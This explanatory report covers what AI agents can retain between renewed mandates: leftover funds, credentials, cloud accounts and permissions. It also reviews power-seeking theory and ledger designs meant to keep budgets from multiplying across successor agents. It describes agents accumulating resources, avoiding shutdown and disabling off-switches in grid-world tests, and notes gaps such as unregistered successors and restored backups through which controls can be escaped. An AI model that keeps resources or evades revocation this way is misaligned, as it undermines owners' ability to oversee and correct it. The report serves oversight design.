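# What AI agents keep between renewed mandates: compute, funds, credentials and permissions

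## What an AI agent can keep when its mandate is renewed

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little human supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a goal in ordinary language, chooses a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and chooses the next step. A step might be querying a database, sending an email, starting a program or paying a bill. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for logging in online, distinguishes agents from other AI systems by whether they take action, so a chatbot that only writes text is not an agent. An agent needs things that such a chatbot doesn't, such as money, accounts, keys and permission to use other people's systems,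 and it can still have them after the job that required them ends.

The owner of an agent, the person or organisation that answers for it, can set it an open-ended goal, such as keeping an office supplied. The owner can instead issue a mandate, which is a bounded assignment with a task, an end date and stated resources, such as buying the office's supplies for March for at most 1,000 dollars. The renewal is the owner's decision, at the end of March, on whether to issue another mandate, either to the same agent or to a successor (a later version, copy or replacement that takes over the work).

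If the owner does nothing, an agent on a monthly mandate is supposed to stop when the month ends, while an agent with an open-ended goal carries on until somebody stops it. This difference remains even if twelve monthly mandates lead to exactly the same purchases as one goal pursued for a year. Each renewal also gives the owner a natural moment to check the work and change the terms, which is part of why the engineer Eric Drexler has argued for organising AI around bounded tasks.

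These advantages depend on the end date applying to the resources as well as the task. Any resource from one mandate that is still usable in the next is carry-over. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and access, contrasts these agents with ones that reset after every task. A designer can judge a resetting agent's safety one task at a time because nothing from earlier tasks affects the current one, which is no longer true once permissions, keys and commitments persist.

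*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical organisation that lets an agent handle purchasing. The organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the ability to do everything the agent can do, including approve payments. Renewing the agent's mandate every month would not have helped this organisation if each renewal had covered the task and left the access unchanged.

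### A purchasing agent on a monthly mandate

A small company might use an agent to buy its supplies and renew the agent's mandate every month. Each mandate would give the agent $1,000 to spend and read access to a supplier database.

While working, the agent has also acquired some things of its own. It opened an account with a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computing over the internet) to run a small program that checks prices every night. The provider issued one API key for the account, a string of characters that a program sends with each request so that the provider's computers will accept it. The agent also has contacts at two suppliers, salespeople who answer its emails and know what it usually orders.

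Agents can already open accounts like this one. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, announced in April that an agent could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, register a web domain and receive an API token, which works like a key. Stripe, a payments company, vouches for the human user. The user must accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and the agent asks for approval at some points, but nobody has to fill in a sign-up page or paste in a key.

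By default, Stripe limits the agent to $100 per calendar month with any one provider. This limit is not tied to any mandate. An agent that used five providers could spend $500 a month without exceeding it.

### Permissions, grants and credentials

People often use "permission", "grant" and "credential" loosely, but the differences matter when somebody tries to revoke access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading the supplier database. A grant is the decision that gives an agent one or more permissions. A credential is the key, token or password with which the agent exercises them.

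A credential can give an agent far more access than its task needs. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository (a project's store of code). This requires two read-only tools. But if the user connects the assistant with an older, broad type of token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

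Standing access is access that stays valid whether or not a current task needs it. The purchasing agent has standing access if it can still read the supplier database on April 1 and nobody has issued a mandate for April.

Expiry ends access at a set time without anyone having to act. But many systems automatically replace expired tokens, so the lifetime of a single token may not show how long access lasts. A credential can also expire after a set number of uses. South recommends this for fast agents, which can do a great deal of damage before a time limit takes effect.

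Revocation withdraws a grant or credential before it would expire. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes the completion of a task among the *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) triggers for revocation,

 alongside events such as a leaked key or a change of model, and describes the job as harder than removing a departing employee's access.

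Clawback goes further, and recovers or cancels everything an agent holds when its mandate ends. If the company only deletes the cloud account's API key on March 31, the agent can no longer send requests with that key, but the account stays open. The nightly program keeps running there, the provider keeps billing for it, and anyone who can log in can create a new key.

South finds the same gap in the agent's identity, the entry that other systems use to identify it. An agent may keep its registration and trust relationships after someone revokes its access. Removing it completely means deleting that entry, passing the deletion on to every connected system, and transferring or shutting down whatever the agent owned. There is no settled practice for much of this. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards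 and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

### Five kinds of carry-over

An agent can keep five kinds of things, which differ in who has a record of them and how fully the owner can recover them.

| Kind | Who records it | Can the agent copy it? | Can the owner recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumables (money, computing credits) | The bank, card company or cloud provider | No | The unspent part; the rest only through a refund |
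| Credentials | The issuer, though usually not the copies | Yes, like any text | The issuer can stop accepting the credential, which disables every copy |
| Permissions | The system that holds the resource | Only where that system lets the agent delegate | Yes, for future use |
| Accounts the agent opened | The outside provider, and the owner only if someone reports the account | No, but the account can issue new keys | Only by closing the account, which takes a login or the provider's help |
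| Outside relationships | The other party, in its emails and memory | The agent can introduce a successor | No; the owner can only tell the other party that the mandate is over |

Consumables can be miscounted, even though a dollar cannot be in two places. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with authority to buy one item that passes the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. A connection that fails halfway through a purchase causes a similar problem, because the agent may not know whether the order went through and whether the money is still available. Prepaid computing credits are also hard to account for, because the company's books show the money as spent while the agent can still use the credits.

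Withdrawing a permission restricts only future actions. It blocks the next query to the supplier database, but the agent keeps the information it has already read. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a credential also does not cancel an order the agent has already submitted. The company needs the supplier's cooperation to cancel it.

Accounts and relationships are harder still, because someone else holds the main record. Cloudflare's arrangement is relatively favourable to the owner, since it ties the new account to an identified human user. If an agent signed up elsewhere with its own email address, the owner's only record might be a line on a card statement. The owner may not have even that for the two suppliers, and whether they can hold the company to a promise the agent made is a legal question.

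Researchers have paid much less attention to how agents give things up than to how they keep them. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues sorted by operation, 269 cover retrieving stored state and 27 cover rolling it back. These are counts of publications, and Ding and colleagues do not present their collection as complete, so the counts are weak evidence of how companies run their agents.

### The last day of the month

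Suppose that by March 31 the agent has spent 640 of its 1,000 dollars. If nobody at the company acts, this is what remains:

- 360 dollars
- read access to the supplier database
- the API key, along with any copies of it
- the cloud account, where the price check still runs every night
- two suppliers whose salespeople still take the agent's emails as coming from the company

If the company renews, the agent starts April with 1,360 dollars. At the same rate of spending, it would start the twelfth month with 4,960 dollars, under a mandate that still allows 1,000. If the company does not renew, it withholds only the next 1,000 dollars, and the agent keeps everything on the list.

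*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers shutting down agents during safety tests, warns that work an agent has delegated, scheduled or launched can continue after the agent is switched off. Stopping the agent can even start a program, if that program is set to run when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. The paper proposes recording all such work and the permissions behind it, and disabling any such trigger before stopping the agent. This is easier in a test environment, where the testers control most of the machines, than when an agent deals with outside firms.

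### Three designs against carry-over

Expiring grants put an end date on the access itself. The purchasing agent's right to read the supplier database would lapse on March 31, and the company would have to grant it again for April.

Clawback means recovering whatever is left when the mandate ends. The company, or a program acting for it, would take back the 360 dollars, withdraw the database access, delete the key, close the cloud account and write to the two suppliers.

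A per-mandate budget caps the money, computing and other consumables that the agent can use under one mandate. With monthly mandates and a budget of 1,000 dollars each, the agent would start April with 1,000 dollars, regardless of how much was left over from March.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines versions of all three in a product that lends cloud accounts to people for experiments. AWS's *Concepts and definitions* describes a lease as the temporary allocation of an account to a user, with a set budget or duration. If the user crosses a threshold, the system can freeze the account, which cuts off the user's access and lets a manager review its contents. When the lease ends, the system deletes what the user created so that someone else can use the account, according to AWS's *Account lifecycle*.

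The clean-up has limits even there, because the deletion tool removes only what AWS's *Account Cleaner components* calls "supported" resources. It also works because the organisation controlled the account before lending it out. The purchasing agent's company has no such control over an account that the agent opened elsewhere, and a deletion tool cannot remove the contacts in a salesperson's address book.

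## Theory: why leftover resources matter when every task is short

Leftover money, keys and accounts would be a smaller problem if agents on short mandates had no use for them. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) implies that such agents would rarely need them. It describes advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Each service does a bounded job with bounded resources, and nobody has to build a single agent that pursues its own goals in the world.

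Software can start on demand, do its job and stop. It need not accumulate changes from one job to the next or pursue anything beyond the job. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and the same would be true of a far more intelligent version. Drexler argues that researchers often assume instead that an advanced AI will resemble an animal, which exists continuously, learns from its own experience and looks after itself.

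Drexler also expects stronger optimisation to make such systems more frugal. If designers penalise resource use, any resources a system uses for long-term plans lower its score. Designers can set the penalty above the market price of the resources to restrain the system further. In a later essay, Drexler proposes dividing large projects among AI systems that plan, criticise and act separately. He contrasts this arrangement with open-ended goals, which may motivate secret plans to gain power, and writes that "[b]ounded tasks include time and budget constraints."

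A budget constraint limits what an agent spends, but someone still has to collect what is left. The purchasing agent differs from a translation system because the bank, the cloud provider and the suppliers keep records beyond March. A bounded goal also gives the agent no reason to clean up afterwards. Closing the cloud account takes several steps that don't help buy March's supplies, so an agent trained to save steps would probably skip them.

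### Why power helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, made the opposing argument that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. An agent built to cure a disease and one built to make paperclips would both do better with more money and computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. This is known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of intermediate goals includes self-preservation, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

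Even a narrow goal can give an AI a reason to acquire resources. Drexler recalls an example from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine that must play the best possible game of chess converts every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler accepts the argument for goals of indefinite scope and duration but rejects it for bounded tasks, where long-term plans would waste resources.

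So the wording of a mandate matters. "Keep the company well supplied" is unbounded even if the owner reissues it every month, because an agent could serve it in March by securing money and contacts for April. "Buy March's supplies for at most 1,000 dollars" is bounded, but even a bounded task can give an agent reason to gather more than it turns out to need. For example, a second payment card is useful on March 5 if the first one might fail, and the agent may still have it on April 1, when it has no use for it.

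Agents may not act on these incentives. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. His main target is the prediction that AI agents will disempower humanity, which requires them to pursue power to an extreme degree. Carry-over requires much less, because an agent can leave an account open without seeking power at all.

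*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the older argument. Tarsney proves that power, under several definitions, is useful for most possible final goals, assuming that the agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability). But he also proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, we might not be able to say whether a leftover cloud account gives an agent more power than a leftover 360 dollars. Tarsney expects the argument to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and a purchasing agent does not have that chance.

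### The theorem on optimal policies

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, with a finite set of states, a set of actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

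The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the agent's planning horizon. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the reward in the next state.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

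V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting in state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent gets it whatever it does next. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

One of the paper's examples has random rewards between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. In a room with two states where the agent can stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers, because it can pick the better state. In another two-state room, the agent can stay in only one state and must leave the other immediately. Its power there is also 2/3 when the horizon is very short, but falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because being able to stay in a good state matters more to an agent with a long future.

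In the theorems, a claim about "most" reward functions covers every possible way of shuffling any given function's rewards among the states. If going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have on the left, plus some more, then at least as many of the shuffled functions favour going right as favour going left, under certain conditions on how the paths overlap.

This holds for any γ, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. Another result covers many more environments and applies at γ = 1, where the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, this agent does best by avoiding shutdown, because shutdown would leave it in a single permanent state. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

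An agent whose goal ends on March 31 may still benefit from extra options early in the month, since a month can contain thousands of steps. But the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has any reason to still have those options in April.

The theorem also doesn't directly predict what trained models do. It covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained models are rarely optimal in complicated settings. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends part of the theory to slightly suboptimal policies. But to apply that extension to a real model, someone would still have to identify a reward function and show that the model is close enough to optimal for it.

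A deeper problem with counting reward functions is that training doesn't pick one at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Thorstad illustrates the problem by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting method implies that most agents would go there. A sophisticated agent might regard all those states as much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour in the original problem too. The theorem therefore shows how an incentive can arise, but finding out how often agents act on it requires experiments.

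### How renewal can favour well-equipped agents

Resources can build up even if no agent seeks them. An owner deciding whether to renew a mandate may prefer an agent that already has a working cloud account and two suppliers who answer its emails, because a replacement would have to set this up again.

Drexler's own account allows for this. He describes "tropisms", by analogy with plants growing towards light, in which a whole system drifts in a direction that no part of it planned. AI systems avoid being scrapped by providing valuable services, which is also how they typically acquire resources.

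Suppose that 100 companies each have a purchasing agent and that all the agents do equally good work. Fifty of them habitually leave their accounts open at the end of the month, and the other fifty close them. In each round, the companies renew 90 percent of the agents with open accounts and 60 percent of the rest. Half of the replacements leave accounts open. After one round, an average of 57.5 agents leave accounts open. The number rises to about 79 after twelve rounds and levels off at 80, even though no agent has changed its habits or planned for the following month.

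Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found a related effect in machine learning. They trained simple agents on a game in which cooperating loses half a point now but gains one point in the next round. They set γ = 0 so that training ignored future rewards, and ordinary training produced agents that almost never cooperated.

They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. With this addition, the agents often learned to cooperate. The inner training was as short-sighted as before, but the outer process copied agents that were benefiting from their own earlier investments. Larger populations and more frequent copying strengthened the effect. Even without the outer process, a short horizon did not always prevent cooperation.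 With Q-learning, a common training method, agents in three of five runs kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy that rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, though cooperation could still reach 20 percent with ten learners and copying after every step. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender. A company could do something similar by giving the cloud account to a different agent each month. No agent would then gain an advantage at renewal from having opened the account, but the account would still exist.

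Population-based training is only loosely comparable to renewal, because it repeatedly copies learned behaviour, whereas an owner might renew the same unchanged model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that outer selection may be much weaker than the training inside it. He treats goals that reach beyond one training episode as a separate question about motives. Krueger and colleagues didn't study owners. Owners may plausibly favour well-equipped agents, but a security-conscious company might prefer agents that hold less, and a company that passes every account on to the replacement would have no reason to favour the old agent.

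### How quickly leftovers build up

A simple model shows how much depends on the clean-up between mandates. It is an illustration and does not come from data. Suppose that an agent adds *a* items during each mandate, such as keys or accounts, and that the close-out at the end removes a fraction *c* of everything it holds. If S is the stock it brought into the mandate, the stock it takes into the next one is:

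S(next) = (1 − c) × (S + a)

The stock stops growing when the close-out removes as many items as the agent adds. Setting S(next) equal to S gives a steady state of a(1 − c)/c. The table shows an agent that starts with nothing and adds three items per mandate.

| Fraction removed (c) | Stock after 1 mandate | Stock after 12 mandates | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
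| 0.2 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 12 |
| 0 | 3 | 36 | None; it keeps growing |

The agent behaves identically in every row. The purchasing agent's unspent money was a case of c = 0, with 360 dollars added each month. Improving close-out makes the most difference when it is poor. Raising c from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the steady state from 12 items to 7, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts it by less than half an item. The stock is larger during a mandate than between mandates; at c = 0.2, the agent eventually holds 15 items just before each close-out and 12 after it.

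The model treats all items alike, which probably makes it too optimistic. Suppose that one of the three new items each month is something the close-out never finds, such as an account that nobody reported, and that the close-out removes 80 percent of the rest. In the first month it removes 1.6 of the three items, or about 53 percent. After twelve mandates the agent would have 12.5 items, and the total would keep rising by one a month. If the close-out instead removed 53 percent of all items each month, the total would level off at about 2.6. An owner who measures only the close-out's average success would miss the growth.

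Leftovers can also help an agent acquire more. For example, an agent can use a leftover cloud account to issue new keys. If every four items brought into a mandate lead to one extra item, a stock that loses 20 percent at each close-out no longer levels off but grows by 2.4 items per mandate. The number of items is only a rough measure of power, though, because one administrator key can matter more than a dozen read-only keys.

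### Penalising changes in an agent's abilities

Designers could also try to make the agent itself avoid gaining power. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for these other goals and can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, act) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took an action in situation s and then did its best to pursue goal i. Qᵢ(s, wait) is the same quantity if it did nothing for one step. The formula is:

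Penalty = sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, act) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|

Adjusted reward = task reward − λ × Penalty / Scale

Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, wait) values, which makes the penalty relative to what the agent could already do. The designer sets λ (lambda), and a higher value makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the purchasing agent has three auxiliary goals and could expect a reward of 10 on each if it waited. Opening a cloud account would change these to 14, 11 and 10. The penalty is 5 and the scale is 30, so with λ = 0.6 the agent loses 0.1 of reward. It would still open the account if doing so added 0.3 to its task reward, but not if it added only 0.05.

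The vertical bars in the formula mean gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, where an agent could take actions such as pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner or disabling its own off-switch. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five, but a version that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the same choice as a way to avoid giving agents an incentive to preserve particular capabilities.

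For the purchasing agent, the method would discourage opening accounts or collecting keys that add little to the task. It would also discourage interfering with the owner's close-out, if the agent looks far enough ahead. A simpler version that compared only one step of acting with one step of waiting failed the off-switch test, because most of the effect came later. Leftover resources can also have a delayed effect, since a spare key may matter only in April. If the auxiliary goals end with the March mandate, the penalty does not count that value.

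The method gives the agent no reason to return what it already has. Waiting never incurs a penalty, so on March 31 the agent can leave the cloud account open without being penalised. The formula would penalise closing it, because that would reduce what the agent could do. If grants of access expired, waiting would mean losing access, and the formula would penalise an agent that tried to extend it.

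The penalty can also fail when the agent copies a key to a successor. The agent's own abilities may hardly change, so the penalty could be close to zero even though two agents can now use the account. The designer would have to count what the successor can do as well, which is much harder for a company that deals with outside suppliers than in a grid world, where the designer knows every possible move.

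## Formal proofs: keeping budgets and permissions from multiplying across successors

Counting what successors can do is easier from outside the agents, with a ledger that every payment has to pass through. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out rules for such a ledger. Its subject is authorization succession, meaning what happens to an agent's money and permissions when one or more successors take over its work. Both authors list the Canadian company Accentrust as an affiliation, alongside American universities.

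The opening example is an agent that may spend up to 100 units and run as one live process. It produces two modified versions of itself. Both changes are harmless, and each version, reviewed alone, stays within the original limits. A rule that checks successors one at a time therefore gives each the parent's grant, so together they can spend 200 units and run as two processes.

Permissions can also combine. Suppose one successor keeps the right to read confidential data and the other keeps the right to send messages outside the company. Neither can leak the data alone, but they can together, even though nobody authorised it.

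Simple arithmetic prevents the budget from doubling within a single tree of helpers. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent's own costs plus the budgets it hands out to fit within its own budget. An agent with 100 units that spends 20 itself can give its helpers at most 80. The proof starts with agents that have no helpers and works up the tree, showing at each level that the total stays within budget even if agents retry or change their plans. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies similar limits to things other than money, including the number of irreversible actions and how many times agents can pass a job on. These limits can fall but never rise as agents pass the job on.

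Successors complicate this arithmetic because an old version may still be running when the new one starts, somebody may restore it from a backup, or a copy may be offline when the owner revokes its parent.

### The registry, the ledger and the broker

Zhu and Wang call each version or copy of an agent a generation. Their design has three main components, all outside the agents' control.

The registry records each generation's code and settings, its parent, the original grant behind its authority and a serial number that the registry never reuses. Two copies with identical code have different serial numbers, so neither can use an approval issued for the other.

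The ledger records what each grant allows, what the active generations may still do and spend, what they have already spent, and which generations the owner has revoked.

Agents can take protected actions, such as making payments, only through the broker. When the purchasing agent asks to pay a supplier 50 dollars, the broker checks that this generation is active, that nobody has revoked it or any of its ancestors, that it has permission to make the payment and that 50 dollars remain. The broker checks and deducts the money in one indivisible step, so two requests cannot both spend the last 50 dollars. If the agent sends an identical request with the same identifier, the broker returns the original receipt and deducts nothing.

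A new generation also needs approval from someone its proposer does not control. So an agent cannot approve its own successor through a second account, as long as the system has correctly recorded who controls that account.

### One grant of 100 units, step by step

A candidate successor starts with no authority. Once it has approval, the ledger reserves the budget it will receive, and the old agent cannot make new payments while the reservation is in place. A single transaction then deactivates the old agent and activates the new one, because a crash between two separate transactions could leave both able to spend. If the old agent has spent 60 of its 100 units, its successor gets at most 40.

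Suppose the successor spends another 15 units and turns out to be faulty, so the owner restores the original code. That code started with 100 units, but the ledger records the restored agent as a new successor, which needs a new serial number and approval. It gets at most the 25 units left. It also cannot regain a permission that the faulty version lacked, because a successor never receives more than its immediate predecessor had.

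A fork divides the remaining budget between two or more successors and simultaneously deactivates the parent. The 25 units might become 15 and 10, and further forks could only divide these amounts again. Permissions need a different rule because using one does not use it up. The theory counts how many active agents hold each permission, while the prototype allows only one holder at a time. Because the parent cannot keep working alongside its successors, an agent handing over half of its job would need another successor to continue the other half.

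To revoke an ancestor, the owner adds it to a permanent list in the ledger. Every generation's record names all its ancestors, and the broker refuses new actions from any generation with an ancestor on the list, so nobody has to find or notify the descendants. If a copy was offline during the revocation and comes back online two months later, the broker refuses its first request.

None of these operations creates money. Only a fresh grant, which Zhu and Wang call an independent re-root, can do that. The ledger accepts a fresh grant only if no older agent in the same population (the group of agents it governs together) is still active. The issuer must be independent of whoever proposed the new agent. The new agent can run the same code as an older one, but it has no parent in the registry and inherits nothing from the old grant.

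| Event | Spent under the current grant | Left for active agents |
|---|---|---|
| The owner grants 100 units | 0 | 100 |
| The first agent spends 60 | 60 | 40 |
| A successor replaces it | 60 | 40 |
| The successor spends 15 | 75 | 25 |
| The owner restores the original code | 75 | 25 |
| The restored agent forks | 75 | 15 + 10 |
| The owner revokes the first agent | 75 | 0 |
| The owner issues a fresh grant of 100 | 0 | 100 |

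### Renewing a mandate under these rules

Zhu and Wang do not discuss mandates, but a renewal that brings new money corresponds to a fresh grant. The purchasing agent spent 640 of its 1,000 dollars in March. If the company deactivates it on March 31 and issues a fresh grant of 1,000 dollars, the April agent starts with 1,000 dollars instead of 1,360. Nobody has to collect the unspent 360 dollars, because no active agent can spend it. If the company instead recorded the April agent as a replacement, that agent would get at most 360 dollars.

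The rule that no older agent may be active also forces some cleanup. If the March agent left a registered helper running, the ledger would reject the April grant until the helper stopped. But the ledger tracks only registered agents, so it would not detect the price-checking program in the outside cloud account.

The model sets two limits on money:

Spent under the grant + left for active agents ≤ size of the grant

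Left for active agents ≤ ceiling for the population

The ceiling stays in force when one grant replaces another. With a ceiling of $1,000, the ledger would reject an April grant of $5,000 even if the issuer had approved it. The model has no operation for raising the ceiling.

For money, the ceiling matters only when the owner issues a grant. No grant can exceed the ceiling and only one is current at a time, so the grant's own limit keeps the agents within the ceiling for the rest of the month. The ceiling can also include rules about combinations of permissions, for example that the active agents must not collectively be able to read confidential data and send it outside.

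Neither limit caps annual spending. Each new grant starts with nothing spent, so twelve renewals allow 12,000 dollars unless the company adds an annual limit. The ceiling and the list of revoked agents also apply to only one population. If the company registered the April agent as the start of a separate population, the March agent could stay active beside it, and earlier revocations would not carry over.

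### What the proofs establish

The central proof lists seven conditions that hold at the start and shows that every permitted operation preserves them. A payment of 10 units adds 10 to the amount spent and takes 10 from the amount left, so their sum stays the same. A replacement or fork passes on no more than the predecessor had left. Revocation only reduces what active agents can spend, and a fresh grant starts a separate account. So no sequence of these operations, however long, can exceed the budget.

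Zhu and Wang also prove that an old agent and its replacement never have authority at the same time, that descendants of a revoked agent cannot begin new protected actions, and that no candidate can activate itself. Actions the broker accepted before a revocation still stand.

These results depend on ten assumptions, and a company could easily violate some of them:

- **Complete mediation.** Every protected action must go through the broker. If the purchasing agent has a card number that it can enter on a supplier's website, the proof does not cover what it spends there.
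- **Complete lineage records.** Every successor must have its correct parent in the registry. If somebody registers a successor without naming its parent, revoking the parent will not stop it.
- **Durable state.** The ledger must never lose or undo a record. If an administrator restores a backup from when the agent had spent 20 units instead of 60, the agent can spend 40 of those units again.

Zhu and Wang's proofs are written mathematics, whereas *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) presents a system for running agents, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code itself. They proved that a new helper's grant never exceeds its parent's, and that a tree of agents cannot spend more than the budget at its root, because parents lend budget to their helpers and cannot create more.

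The budget theorem covers only one batch of loans, and later loans and repayments would need a further proof. The guarantee for the whole tree also leaves out grants that a human issues later, including renewals. So the computer-checked proof is closer to the running code than Zhu and Wang's, but covers less of what happens between mandates.

### Testing the prototype

Zhu and Wang also built a prototype and tested it on 32 cases, setting the correct decision for each in advance. In 24 cases, an agent changes one of six parts of itself, such as its code or its rules for memory. It might reorganise the part without changing what the agent can do, give up some authority, ask for more or weaken a control. The other eight cases include an ordinary replacement, a fresh grant, a budget copied to two successors and an attempt to reuse an old version's authority.

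The prototype ran every case through two interfaces, one using direct calls and the other using messages. It made the right decision in all 64 replays, allowing 28 and refusing 36. In a separate budget test, an agent spent 90 of 100 units and its successor could spend only the remaining 10.

Zhu and Wang compared this with their own simplified versions of other rules. A rule that checked each successor separately got 29 of the 32 cases right, but 24 of the 32 involve a change to a single agent, where such a rule should do well. It failed on the copied budget, the problem that motivated the model. A rule that required identical code got 18 right, because it rejected every legitimate change as well as every violation.

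The crash tests killed the program at 16 points while it was saving a replacement agent to disk. After each restart, exactly one agent was active, the old one in 12 runs and the new one in four.

In another test, two candidates competed to replace the same agent, with the commands issued in 32 orders. Each time, exactly one candidate won and the old agent could no longer act. The program handled commands one at a time, so the test shows little about requests that arrive simultaneously at several machines.

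The last tests used OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two public projects in which agents modify or reproduce their own software. Zhu and Wang created one modified descendant with each project's tools and restarted it as a separate process. The broker let the descendant act and refused its predecessor. But the broker ran beside the projects' software and did not control everything it could do.

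The tests are good evidence that the prototype follows the model's rules in these cases. They do not measure how often it would fail in a company, because the researchers chose the cases rather than sampling them from real use. The proof also assumes that somebody checks who is sending each approval, but the prototype does not do this. A company would have to add this check and find every way its agents can spend money.

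### Shared limits and lost replies

The same problem can arise without successors. Zhou and Zhang give the example of two purchasing agents that may each buy one item under a task that allows only one in total. They describe a solution in which each agent reserves the item in a shared record before buying it. The system checks what is left and reserves it in one step, so the second agent finds nothing available.

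Retrying an order after a lost connection needs another safeguard, a stable identifier that lets the supplier recognise the second attempt as the same order. Ordinary software usually repeats the same request, but an agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the order in two or switching to a different tool. The new requests would then no longer carry the old identifier.

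A lost reply can break a budget even when the owner divided it correctly. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, which cites 63 recorded budget overruns, give an example with two agents that may each make one payment:

1. Agent B makes its payment.
2. Agent A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's unused payment to the shared budget.
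4. Agent B receives the returned payment and spends it.
5. Agent A's original payment goes through.

The agents have made three payments under a limit of two. A longer timeout would not solve this, because the controller cannot distinguish a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang instead keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until the service proves what happened. If no proof ever arrives, the owner can write the amount off but cannot make it available again. Every unit therefore stays in exactly one of six categories:

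Available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

Suppose the purchasing agent has spent 640 dollars by March 31 and has sent an order for another 50 dollars without receiving a reply. The company can safely recover 310 dollars. The other 50 must stay on March's account until the supplier confirms whether it received the order.

If a network failure cuts two agents off from each other when only one purchase remains under their shared limit, each may see it as available and buy. To prevent this, the system must assign the purchase to one of them in advance, and the other must refuse to buy even if the first never uses it. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can let both agents spend the same unit while they are out of contact and still guarantee the limit.

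The simplest way to assign money in advance is to split it evenly. Ten agents sharing $1,000 would get $100 each, and an agent that needed $150 could be stuck while the others had money to spare. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets agents transfer unused budget, but only while they can communicate. Zhu and Wang used software to explore a limited range of possible failures, and the software caught a deliberately faulty version of the protocol that returned money after a timeout.

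### Revoking an agent's descendants

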